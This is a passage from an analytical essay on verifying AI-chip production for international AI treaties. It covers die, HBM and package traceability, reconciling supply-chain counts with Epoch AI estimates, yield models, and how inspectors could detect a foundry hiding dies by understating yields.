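Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes spot checks similar to the IAEA's random sampling of containers. Inspectors would pick chips from an operator's list, and the operator would have to produce them. Facilities would have to keep chips for a minimum time, so that an operator couldn't always claim the requested ones had just left. Baker calculates that in a world with 2.5 billion relevant chips, inspectors would need 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation involving 10,000 chips. With the 20.2 million chips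 that Epoch AI estimates, the same formula gives about 4,650 checks a year. Both calculations assume that the missing chips are still on somebody's list.

### Following a die into a server

Factories already use identifiers at nearly every step, mainly to find the causes of defects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability* explains how these identifiers connect. A laser marks each wafer with a code, typically 18 characters long. During wafer test, equipment writes an electronic chip ID (ECID) into many digital dies, recording the production lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer. During packaging, cameras read a square code on the base of each package. At the end of packaging, a machine marks a barcode on the outside of the package, and the plant links this barcode to the code on the base.

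The plant also has to record which dies went onto which base. *Unit Level Traceability for Automotive Semiconductors* (2023), from the packaging company UTAC, describes a system for car chips that stores a die's position on the wafer and on the base when a machine moves it from one to the other. For the invented accelerator, the record would have to link two dies and eight HBM stacks to one package. The server assembler would then link the package to a board, and the board to a server.

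An ECID is hard to change because the equipment writes it by permanently altering tiny fuses in the silicon. According to Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, an attacker could corrupt an ECID by blowing more fuses, but could not set it to a number of their choice without opening the package and rebuilding the circuit. An inspector can read the ECID through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package.

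The links tend to break between companies. SEMI, the semiconductor trade association, acknowledges that firms' unwillingness to share information about devices has hindered end-to-end tracing. It publishes standards meant to solve this. Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* explains that one of them, E142, describes how parts fit together from wafer to finished circuit board. Another, the *Specification for Single Device Traceability for the Supply Chain*, sets minimum requirements for identifiers, including those for devices with several chips. But a common format doesn't oblige a packaging plant to show its records to a memory maker or a government.

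Records can also be too coarse within a single plant. PDF Solutions' *AssemblyOps Datasheet 2026* (2026) describes assembly teams as relying on ECIDs or on tracking whole lots. The company sells software for tracking single devices, so it has an interest in stressing the problem. With lot tracking, a plant may know that 2,000 dies went in and 970 good packages came out, but not which dies are in which package. This is enough to balance totals, but not to trace a particular accelerator back to its wafer.

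Transport is another weak point. Semiconductor Engineering's *Uniquely Identifying PCBs, Subassemblies, And Packaging* quotes a standards specialist who contrasts the security inside factories with the journey between them, where goods are "transported by a guy in a white truck". Someone could open a box, tamper with the contents and print a new barcode label with ordinary office software. Labels with random fibres in the paper are much harder to copy and, by the specialist's estimate, cost about 5% more.

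Scher and Thiergart consider basic serial numbers too weak to rely on against a determined adversary. They suggest a secret key inside each chip, or a physical fingerprint based on tiny manufacturing differences, and expect a secure version to take one to three years to develop. Such a fingerprint generally works only when the chip has power, so inspectors couldn't use it to check chips in a sealed box in a warehouse.

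The records also need protection from tampering. Cankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC must have a list of every AI die it has made, and proposes that the company publish a short code computed from the list. The list would stay secret, but any later change to it would produce a different code, so an insider could no longer delete the entries for stolen chips unnoticed. This would cost almost nothing and seems worth doing soon, since the code would be more convincing if published before a dispute than during one. It would not prove that the list was complete when the code was computed.

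### What existing proposals would record

Most proposals for tracking AI chips focus on the finished product. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of where chips are, but only three include inspections of chip factories. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which the last recorded holder is responsible for a missing chip, which gives every company a reason to check a delivery before signing for it. The scheme also includes random audits of firms from foundries to data centres.

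Baker's proposal, a hypothetical design in an appendix, covers earlier stages of the supply chain. Governments would report the location, specifications and identifiers of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. To catch a foundry that under-reports its output, inspectors could put instruments on the machines, look for undeclared purchases of materials and monitor what leaves the site. These measures would make it harder for a foundry to falsify its figures, but the appendix doesn't include a comparison of die counts with counts of memory or finished packages.

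Scher and Thiergart propose that firms document the transfer and storage of components, and that inspectors audit stocks at foundries. Both would provide data for a cross-check, but Scher and Thiergart leave the details of production tracking to future work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) focus mostly on what chips do once they are running. Their methods include security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic or power use, and interviews with staff. A chip account would support one of their goals, confirming that nobody has a hidden data centre.

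*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more explicit comparison. Chipmakers and their suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales to an international register. Inspectors would check the entries against factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and large users' records of what they had bought and installed. This would link production records to users' records, but the description of the register gives no units, conversion factors or limits for an acceptable gap. An inspector with a factory log in wafers and a customs form in servers would still have to work out whether the two agreed.

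Article VI of the draft treaty covers the widest range of production stages. Monitoring would start when HBM and logic dies are made, continue through testing, packaging and assembly, and end only when the chips are in a declared facility. A cross-check needs those stages, but the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex. The draft would also halt AI chip production at any plant without acceptable tracking, but it does not define what counts as acceptable.

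## Matching dies, memory and packages

The 100,000 hypothetical accelerators should match about 103,100 package starts, 206,200 good dies, 824,700 HBM stacks and 5,290 wafers in the earlier stages' records. If the packaging plant keeps 3,000 of the accelerators off its books and declares 97,000, which figures stop matching depends on what else it falsifies.

| What the plant reports | Its own balance | Against the foundry's shipments | Against the memory makers' shipments | Failure rate |
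|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 fewer accelerators | 6,000 dies and 24,000 stacks missing | Agrees | Agrees | 3% |
| The 3,000 as failed packages | Zero | Agrees | Agrees | 6% |
| 3,000 fewer accelerators and fewer parts received | Zero | 6,186 dies too few | 24,744 stacks too few | 3% |
| The same, with the foundry's help | Zero | Agrees | 24,744 stacks too few | 3% |

If the plant reports the missing accelerators as failed packages, an inspector can ask to see all 6,093 rejects. If the plant instead claims to have received fewer parts, it avoids that check, but its counts won't match either supplier's.

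The foundry could realistically help, because TSMC both makes and packages dies. A company that does both could report 200,000 good dies instead of 206,186, which lowers the die yield only from 65% to 63%. But other companies supply the memory, so the 24,744 surplus stacks would still show up. Unless the chip designer is part of the scheme, it might notice too, since it pays for the dies and the packaging.

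The ratio of missing dies to missing memory stacks helps to identify what has gone missing. Each accelerator contains two dies and eight stacks, so a gap of 6,000 dies and 24,000 stacks suggests that whole packages are missing. If only the 24,000 stacks are missing, someone has probably removed loose memory. If only dies are missing, that suggests another plant is packaging them with memory from elsewhere.

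### Estimating the account from public data

Nobody outside the industry has the counts for this comparison. The closest public attempt is a model described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). For each quarter of 2024 and 2025, it estimates how much of the world's advanced logic, CoWoS packaging and HBM went into accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI calculates the parts needed from the number of accelerators sold, compares the result with estimated total supply, and lists the remainder as "Other".

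The formulas follow the same logic as the invented example:

logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM cost = accelerators × gigabytes in each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

With dies for 30 accelerators on each wafer, the first formula gives 5,287 wafers, as before. The packaging plant also uses wafers, from which it cuts the silicon sheet that sits under the dies and memory. If each packaging wafer holds 15 packages, the plant needs 6,873 packaging wafers. If each memory stack holds 24 gigabytes, the memory costs about $297 million at $15 per gigabyte, the central price in Epoch AI's cost estimate for Nvidia's B200 accelerator.

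Total supply has to be estimated differently for each part. For dies, Epoch AI starts with the wafer revenue that TSMC reports for each generation of its manufacturing process. It divides these amounts by an estimated price per wafer, about $20,000 for the 3 nm process and $17,500 for the older 5 nm one, then adds about a tenth for other foundries. For packaging, it draws a straight line between analysts' year-end capacity estimates. For HBM, it divides one memory maker's HBM revenue by that company's estimated market share. SK Hynix, for example, said HBM made up over 40% of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory chips, in late 2024 (The Korea Times, 2025).

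Epoch AI counts back from an accelerator's sale to the quarter in which manufacturers probably used its parts. It assumes a lag of 10 weeks for logic (plausibly 8 to 14), 8 weeks for packaging (6 to 10) and 8 weeks for memory (8 to 16). If designers sell the 100,000 hypothetical accelerators between July and September, about 550,000 of the HBM stacks belong to the previous quarter. The lag for logic excludes fabrication, which takes about three months on the 5 nm process and longer on 3 nm, according to the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. The logic die in an accelerator sold in early December may therefore have started fabrication in June.

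Unsold inventory has also used up parts. Nvidia publishes the value of its inventory but not what is in it, so Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of the value relates to AI chips and divides that by what each chip costs to make. It also assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips already have their memory. For AMD, it excludes unfinished chips because most appear in the next quarter's sales and would be counted twice. Google's and Amazon's manufacturing partners hold the two companies' unfinished chips, so there is no comparable inventory figure. Epoch AI instead projects Google's and Amazon's early-2026 output from past growth and a sales forecast by Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips.

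Some accelerators use up parts but never reach a customer. In April 2025 new US restrictions blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI estimates that this stock was equivalent to 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports, and adds them back to the quarters in which manufacturers used the parts. A count based only on sales would have shown parts for more than half a million accelerators as missing, even though no one had done anything wrong.

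Epoch AI tested the model by comparing its results with estimates from the bank JP Morgan and the research firms SemiAnalysis, TrendForce and Global Semi Research.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, first quarter of 2025 | 244,000 | 215,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, fourth quarter of 2025 | 400,000 | 385,000 (SemiAnalysis) |
| Nvidia's packaging wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
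| AMD's packaging wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's packaging wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |

The estimates agree well, given that companies keep these figures secret. JP Morgan's higher number for Google may include other companies' chips that Broadcom also handles. But errors small enough for market analysis are still large for an inspector. The two estimates for Nvidia in 2024 differ by less than 3%, or 5,000 packaging wafers, which could hold 75,000 of the invented accelerators.

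As of November 26, 2026, the model's data ended in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. The accelerator sales estimates that feed the model are more recent, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an update on November 24.

### How much of each stage goes into AI

In 2025 the four designers took about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of advanced logic. The rest of the logic went into phones, computers, networking equipment and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone probably used more 3 nm-family wafers than all four AI designers together.

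These shares determine what an authority can learn from a stage's total output. If someone secretly made another 100,000 of the invented accelerators during the year, the parts would have to come from the supply that the four designers did not use.

| Part | Supply in 2025 | Not used by the four designers | Needed for 100,000 accelerators | Share of the unused part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.8 million wafers | 3.4 million wafers | 5,287 wafers | 0.15% |
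| CoWoS packaging | 640,000 wafers | 83,000 wafers | 6,873 wafers | About 8% |
| HBM | $35 billion | $3.5 billion | $297 million | About 8.5% |

An 8% change might be noticeable if the authority had real counts, but a 0.15% change would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation in phone production. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month on its 3 nm process alone in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). The 5,287 wafers would take up about one day of that capacity.

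Foundries have to report dies by product, because the total number of wafers is a poor guide to how many AI dies they made. Even then, a foundry could record AI wafers as phone wafers, or a customer could deceive the foundry. A customer seems to have deceived TSMC in the case of Huawei, which US export controls bar from using the foundry. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million TSMC dies for its Ascend accelerators, reportedly through another TSMC customer. Notebookcheck reports that a teardown of one of these accelerators found TSMC dies next to memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

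TSMC's wafer count may have been accurate, since the foundry had made the dies and sold them. An authority could have found the problem only by asking the customer which packages its dies had gone into. The customer would have had difficulty explaining nearly three million large dies without matching finished accelerators.

AI's share of advanced logic is rising, which should make the totals more useful. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimate in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026, and expect 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 10%, because they leave out the 5 nm process and include the ordinary processors and networking chips that work alongside accelerators. An authority would still have to separate those chips from accelerator dies.

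Package counts may become a less reliable guide to the number of accelerators. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports industry talk that TSMC's CoWoS output could reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, about three times the capacity at the end of 2025. Yang (2026), in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*, reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for processors will increase AMD's use of CoWoS. If so, a package count will include more products that aren't accelerators. Some accelerators are also packaged outside TSMC. Chiam and colleagues mention that Nvidia used the packaging firm Amkor for H200s bound for China, and that Google and Amazon are adopting an Intel process. If investigators counted only TSMC's packaging, the parts for these accelerators would appear to be missing.

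### The unattributed memory of late 2024

Epoch AI could not attribute 36% of the world's HBM for the last quarter of 2024 to any of the four designers. That share was worth about $2.65 billion in a market of $7.5 billion.

Chinese stockpiling is the obvious explanation. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped the 7 million stockpiled stacks between December 2, 2024, when the US government announced its HBM restrictions, and December 31, the deadline for complying. Epoch AI assumes these were mostly 16-gigabyte stacks at $12–15 per gigabyte, which makes them worth $1.3–1.7 billion, or between half and two-thirds of the unattributed memory. Samsung also reported increased HBM sales in its presentation for the quarter, but didn't say where the memory went.

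The percentage is less striking given that the four designers took 64–68% of HBM throughout 2024, leaving about a third unattributed in every quarter. The change is clearer in dollars. On these shares, the unattributed amount rose from roughly $1.6–1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, then fell to about $940 million in the first quarter of 2025. Stockpiling could also explain the unattributed HBM in the earlier quarters. Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported in August 2024 that Chinese companies had been buying more HBM since early that year. One of their sources said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half.

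The estimates for Huawei's dies and memory can also be compared with each other. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculate that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910B accelerators and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910B needs one die and four HBM stacks, while a 910C, like the invented accelerator, needs two dies and eight stacks. All these accelerators would use 11.6 million stacks. The same analysts put the Chinese stockpile at 13 million, enough for all the TSMC dies with about 1.4 million stacks left for dies made in China. The estimates come from one research firm, so they don't confirm each other, but the calculation shows how an authority could estimate what an undeclared producer can build.

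At least part of the $2.65 billion has other explanations. The "Other" row includes memory bought by companies that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, and stock held by manufacturing partners. It also includes every error in the rest of the model. If the HBM market was 10% smaller than estimated that quarter, the unattributed amount falls from $2.65 billion to $1.9 billion. A 10% error in the total therefore changes the unattributed amount by 28%, because that amount is the difference between two larger numbers.

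The fall in early 2025 may have had more than one cause too. A Samsung executive blamed a temporary gap in HBM demand partly on export controls and partly on major customers waiting for an improved product, according to *Samsung eyes chip recovery in Q2 with its improved HBM3E*. The size of the fall also depends on when the memory was used. If the four designers' manufacturers had used $500 million of the memory assigned to early 2025 before the new year, the unattributed amounts would be $2.15 billion and $1.44 billion, and the fall would be less than half as large.

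Stockpiling still seems the most likely explanation, mainly because the reports of Samsung's shipments match both the product and the month. Nobody could have distinguished a Chinese stockpile from memory stored for Google using the remainder alone. Samsung's shipment records would have shown where the stacks went, though perhaps not who ended up with them. TrendForce cites a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggesting that Huawei may have bought much of its memory through shell companies.

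Memory also continued to reach China after the restrictions took effect. The restrictions covered loose HBM, but a package containing HBM was still legal if its computing power was low enough. Patel and colleagues allege that companies placed Samsung memory beside a cheap logic die and shipped the package to China for buyers to remove the memory. They believe the packages used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy. In a later article, Patel and colleagues wrote that this particular route had probably closed after they exposed it.

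In such a scheme the totals could agree, because every memory stack goes into a package and the plant ships every package. An authority would notice the scheme only if it checked what kind of die each package contained. It should therefore match memory to named products and ask why a simple chip needs expensive memory.

### Estimates on both sides

A cross-check is convincing only if the two sides come from different sources, and in public data they overlap. Estimates of accelerators sold and of parts supplied both depend on company revenue divided by estimated prices or market shares. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) also used a forecast of Amazon's chip production to judge how many Amazon accelerators there could be. Morgan Stanley based this forecast on CoWoS allocations, so comparing the result with CoWoS capacity is partly circular. Some outside comparisons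 have a similar problem. Epoch AI takes its packaging capacity figures largely from the industry website SemiWiki, then compares its results for AMD and Google with SemiWiki's estimates of their shares.

To see the effect of the timing assumptions, suppose sales of the invented accelerator grow by 20% a quarter, from 100,000 to 120,000 and then 144,000. With the eight-week lag for memory, the first quarter's stacks are enough for about 113,000 accelerators. With a sixteen-week lag, the longest that Epoch AI considers plausible, they are enough for about 125,500. The difference is nearly 100,000 stacks, and it comes entirely from the assumed lag.

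Epoch AI's results have changed with its assumptions. An earlier version of its model assumed a 16-week lag for logic and found that the four designers used about 12% of advanced logic in 2025, compared with about 10% in the current version. Both percentages correspond to roughly 400,000 wafers. Most of the difference comes from the estimate of total production, because the longer lag meant comparing the designers' wafers with an earlier period, when foundries were making fewer.

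Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different plausible inputs to see how much the uncertainties matter. For 2025 as a whole, the four designers used more HBM than the world produced in about 5% of runs, and more packaging than existed in almost none. For the first quarter alone, the central estimate had them using 99% of packaging capacity, and many runs exceeded 100%. The annual remainders are therefore more believable than the quarterly ones, but relying on them would delay the detection of missing chips.

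Price changes can also distort stack counts, because Epoch AI measures HBM in dollars to match the published market estimates. TrendForce expects the average price to rise by 122% in 2027 (Sean, 2026, *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*). If an authority converted dollars to stacks at the old price, it would count more than twice as many stacks as there were. It should have memory makers report stacks by type and capacity, which they must already know to invoice customers.

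An outsider with exact counts of stacks and accelerators would still need to know how many packages failed. Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200, which has two dies like the invented accelerator, allows for a packaging yield between 65% and 95%. The 100,000 invented accelerators need about 842,000 HBM stacks at a 95% yield and about 1.23 million at 65%. The difference is enough memory for more than 48,000 accelerators.

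## Allowing for defective and downgraded dies

Outsiders know even less about die yields than about packaging yields. Epoch AI puts the yield of advanced logic dies between 50% and 85%, with lower yields for larger dies. The 5,287 wafers in the invented example have room for about 317,200 dies, so at those yields they could supply between 158,600 and 269,600 good ones. Before packaging losses, that is enough for 79,000 to 135,000 accelerators. A foundry could therefore under-report its good dies and still stay well within that range.

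### Why large dies fail more often

Fabrication always leaves some faults on a wafer, such as a dust particle or a badly printed line. One fault in the wrong place can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If faults land independently and at random, the Poisson formula gives the share of dies that escape them:

Y = exp(−AD)

Here Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of faults per square centimetre that would ruin a die. With a defect density of 0.1, a die of 8 square centimetres has 0.8 such faults on average, so the yield is exp(−0.8), or 45%.

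In practice faults tend to cluster. A scratch may put ten faults on two dies and leave their neighbours clean, so the same number of faults ruins fewer dies. For this reason *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls the Poisson predictions "badly pessimistic" for large chips. The usual alternative is the negative binomial formula, which lets the expected number of faults vary from die to die. *Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for chips built from several dies, uses it in this form:

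Y = (1 + AD/c)^(−c)

Here c is the cluster parameter. A small c means strong clustering, and as c grows the yield approaches the Poisson value. With c = 3, the same die has a yield of (1 + 0.8/3)^(−3), or 49%.

| Die area | Poisson yield | Negative binomial yield, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 91% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 69% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 49% |

All three rows assume a defect density of 0.1. The steep fall is one reason designers split a large processor into several smaller dies, or chiplets, in one package. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures*, calculate that going from 24 to 48 processing cores raises the cost by more than 300% on a single die, but by only 100% with six chiplets.

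The formulas explain yields well enough, but an inspector can't use them to check a foundry's figure, because they require the foundry's own defect density and a value of c that engineers choose afterwards to fit the results. Suppose the invented accelerator's dies measure 8 square centimetres and c is 3. A yield of 70% then corresponds to about 33 fatal defects per wafer and a yield of 65% to about 41, and an inspector couldn't rule out the higher number on theoretical grounds.

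### One die design, several products

Many faulty dies still work. A large processor contains many copies of the same circuit, so the maker can switch off the broken copies and sell the die with the working ones, which is called harvesting. Before harvesting, the maker sorts the dies by quality, which is called binning.

Neither version of Nvidia's H100, for example, uses the full design of its die, the GH100. The full design has 144 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the blocks that do the calculations (NVIDIA, 2022). The die measures 8.14 square centimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

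| | Full GH100 design | H100 SXM5 (server module) | H100 PCIe (plug-in card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | 144 | 132 | 114 |
| Share of SMs switched off | None | 8% | 21% |
| HBM stacks | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Nvidia doesn't say why it switches off the SMs. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 specs*, a vendor's guide, says that dies that can't reliably run 132 SMs can ship as the 114-SM card instead of going to waste. That is plausible, but the card also draws half as much power as the server module. Nvidia may have downgraded some dies that could run more SMs, either to save power or to meet demand for a cheaper product. Analysts therefore can't tell from the number of cards sold how many dies were defective.

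Harvesting can raise the yield by far more than five points. Suppose SMs take up half the area of an 8 cm² die, and the maker can switch off up to twelve of them. With a defect density of 0.1, the Poisson formula gives a yield of only 45% for perfect dies. But the maker can also sell nearly every die that has a few faulty SMs, as long as the other half has no defects. The share of dies with no defects in that half is exp(−0.4), or 67%. For the 317,200 dies in the invented example, counting all dies fit for sale instead of only perfect ones adds about 70,000 good dies.

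"Good die" therefore has no fixed meaning until it is defined in the account. In Liu and colleagues' model, a chip counts as functional if enough of its parts still work and can reach one another, and the user sets how many are needed. A foundry makes the same kind of choice when it writes a product's specification.

A foundry's report can therefore be misleading without being false. Suppose 65% of the dies in the invented example meet the accelerator's specification, and another 8% would work in a slower version with more cores switched off. If the foundry calls that 8% defective, about 25,400 usable dies go uncounted, enough for 12,700 slower accelerators at two dies each. These would still be well worth having, since NVIDIA's preliminary figures give the 114-SM H100 80% of the peak speed of the 132-SM version.

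The authority can close this gap by drawing up one balance for each die design instead of one for each product. It would count a die as good if it could work in any product on the authority's list, including products the designer has not yet put on sale. The foundry would give each die a grade, such as full, reduced or reject, and report any later change. A die that moves from an expensive product to a cheap one would then stay in the account, and a reject would stay until someone had confirmed its destruction.

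The conversion factor for memory, by contrast, has to come from the product. An authority that read the GH100 design and assumed six HBM stacks per accelerator would expect 100,000 H100s to contain 600,000 stacks. They contain 500,000, so it would investigate a shortfall of 100,000 stacks that never existed. Spare parts could cause the opposite error. Liu and colleagues also model packages with an extra chiplet that takes over if another one fails during assembly. A package with two working dies and one spare should be counted as using three dies.

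### Losses in memory stacking

HBM has its own yield problem, because every layer of a stack has to work. If a stack has twelve memory dies and the maker adds each one successfully 97% of the time, only 69% of the stacks will be good.

The newest yield figures are for HBM4, the memory used in Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerators, and come from press reports that mostly cite unnamed industry sources. Samsung's yield was below 60% when mass production began in February 2026 and had reached 80% by August, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s HBM4 Yield Reportedly Hits 80% as HBM Race Heats Up* (2026), which relays a Korean newspaper. 권 (2026), in *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름*, put it at about 70% in July.

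SK Hynix's yield is harder to establish. On November 6, *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다* (조, 2026) put it in the mid-60s percent. Six days later, *消息称 SK 海力士 HBM4 良率已突破 70%* (杨, 2026) relayed a Korean report of more than 70%. The company has published no number. In July it told investors that it was securing "stable" yields (Song and Choi, 2026, *HBM4 Yield and Quality Stable… HBM4E Mass Production in 2027*). In October it said only that its yields were among the best in the industry and ahead of its plan.

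The reports may use different measures of yield. 권 distinguishes the yield of Samsung's finished HBM4 from the yield of the memory dies inside it, which had passed 80% early in the year. If the 70% for finished stacks leaves out memory dies that failed before stacking, only about 56% of the memory silicon ends up in a good stack. Financial News' *Samsung pushes HBM lead as HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026) reports the next generation's yield in "reliability tests", a figure a Samsung executive gave at an internal meeting. An authority would have to specify which test it means and what the denominator includes.

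An out-of-date yield figure can also leave many stacks uncounted. At a 60% yield, the memory maker has to start about 1.37 million stacks to deliver the 824,744 that the hypothetical accelerators need. If its yield then rises to 80% and the authority keeps using the old figure, the same number of starts produces 275,000 extra stacks, enough for 34,000 accelerators. Samsung's reported improvement was at least that large and took about six months. The authority should therefore count finished stacks rather than estimate them from starts.

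### Losses in packaging

Packaging plants try to use only dies that have passed a test. If they used untested dies with a 65% yield, both dies would work in only 42% of the hypothetical accelerators, and each of the other packages would waste eight HBM stacks.

Some packages still fail. *CATCH* (2025), another cost model, attributes these losses to failed connections, misaligned dies and, for one delicate bonding method, particles trapped between the surfaces. A bad connection is more likely in a package with more pins, and misalignment is more likely in one with more parts. If a plant places each of the ten parts in the invented accelerator correctly 99.7% of the time, about 97% of the packages will work. The good dies and memory in the other 3% are lost.

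TSMC talks more openly about packaging yields than about die yields. In May 2026, one of its vice presidents said that yields for its newest CoWoS packages exceeded 98% (Chang and Chao, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*, 2026). In August, its head of packaging said that yields were consistently above 98% across several customers' AI products and reached 99% in some cases (TrendForce, *TSMC’s 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield*, 2026). For the dies themselves, TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026) relays only TSMC's claim that yields on the 2 nm process have improved faster than they did on the 3 nm process.

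These are statements by executives at company events, and TSMC has an interest in high numbers. A company hiding accelerators would instead want to report low yields to an inspector. TSMC would have trouble explaining a packaging yield of 93% to an inspector after telling its customers 98%. But yields can legitimately differ between processes. Chang and Chao mention reports of about 90% for EMIB-T, a competing process from Intel. To deliver 100,000 accelerators at that yield, a plant would scrap about 11,100 packages, compared with about 2,000 at 98%.

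A small misstatement of yield matters more at this stage than at the foundry. If the plant in the invented example has a 98% yield but reports 97%, it can keep about 1,030 finished accelerators. A foundry that understates die yield by one percentage point can keep enough dies for about 1,600 accelerators, but only as loose parts.

### What five percentage points can hide

Suppose the foundry's true die yield is 70% but it reports 65%. It makes about 222,000 good dies, declares 206,186 and ships that many to the packaging plant. The plant makes its 100,000 accelerators, the memory makers' figures agree, and every balance comes to zero. The foundry still has about 15,900 undeclared dies, enough for about 7,700 accelerators after packaging losses. That would fill more than 100 of Nvidia's 72-accelerator racks.

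This means reporting 21 failures on each 60-die wafer when only 18 dies failed. Chance alone makes the number of failures vary by more than three between wafers, so no single wafer would look suspicious.

### Checking the reported yield

Counting the dies after wafer test removes the need to assume a yield, but the foundry still runs the test, so it could set the pass mark too high, reject borderline dies and quietly retest them later.

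Inspectors can deal with this by retesting some of the rejects themselves. In the example, the foundry reports about 111,000 rejects, of which 15,900, or one in seven, are good. An inspector who retests 15 rejects at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one good die. One good die is weak evidence, since poor contact between the test probe and the die can make a good die fail even at an honest foundry. A sample of 100 would be much more convincing. If 2% of an honest foundry's rejects pass on a second attempt, its sample would contain two passing dies on average, while the sample from the foundry in the example would average at least fourteen.

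If the foundry has already removed the good dies, the pile will be 15,900 dies short, so inspectors have to count the pile as well as test it. The count and the retest together are probably the best check available, but they require access to the foundry's test equipment and to a test program that the foundry hasn't altered for the inspection.

Wafer maps add a slower check. A wafer map records the test result at every position on the wafer, so an inspector can match it to the electronic chip IDs in the dies. If the foundry has to file each map as soon as it finishes testing, it commits to a list of dies that failed. If one of them later turns up in a working accelerator, the foundry would have to explain how. This check works only if someone finds the accelerator.

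The maps may also reveal clumsy falsification. Real failures often lie along a scratch or near the wafer's edge, while someone who marks good dies as failed at random will spread them too evenly. But a careful foundry could copy the patterns from real wafers, so a realistic map is weak evidence of honesty.

Comparing yields across lots and over time takes less effort, because the authority needs only the foundry's reports. Wafers usually travel in lots of 25, and chance alone would move a lot's average yield by only about one percentage point. Clustered defects make the variation larger, but a sudden five-point fall should still stand out. However, honest yields also change, as they did for Samsung's memory chips, and a foundry that understates its yield from the first lot of a new product never has to report a fall.

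The authority could try to get around this by checking the yield of smaller dies from the same production line. Under the Poisson formula, the yield of an 8 cm² die is the yield of a 1 cm² die raised to the eighth power. If 95% of the small dies work, about 66% of the large ones should. If 94% of the small ones work, the prediction falls to about 61%. A one-point error in the small die's yield therefore becomes a five-point error in the large die's, which is as much as the foundry wants to hide. Harvesting makes the prediction even less reliable. Such comparisons can help inspectors decide which lots to examine, but they can't show whether the foundry is lying.

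HBM receipts limit how many packages can be built, however many dies the foundry has made. The 824,744 declared stacks are enough for 103,093 packages. Turning the hidden dies into accelerators would take another 63,400 stacks, nearly 8% more memory.

A memory maker could supply these by misstating its yield. If it reported 70%, its true yield would need to be about 75.4%, a difference about as large as the one between the two November reports on SK Hynix. So the ceiling is only as reliable as the count of finished stacks. A packaging plant could also fit seven stacks where it declares eight, which would free enough memory for about 12,900 more packages. But buyers would soon notice that an eighth of the memory was missing.

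The ceiling also can't reveal dies that nobody has packaged yet. The foundry could store them until memory became available, or pass them to a buyer that already had some. This is plausible, since Huawei reportedly had both the TSMC dies and the stockpiled Samsung memory. The authority would have to catch dies meant for such a buyer at the foundry.

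## Accounting for scrap, repairs and warranty returns

A write-off takes a unit out of the account, whether or not the unit still works. In the running example, the foundry rejects about 111,000 dies a quarter and the packaging plant rejects 3,093 packages, and data centres later return accelerators that break down. If some of these units still work, or if someone repairs them, usable chips have left the account even though every balance comes to zero. A repaired unit can also enter the account a second time and look like new production.

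### Rejects and rework in the factory

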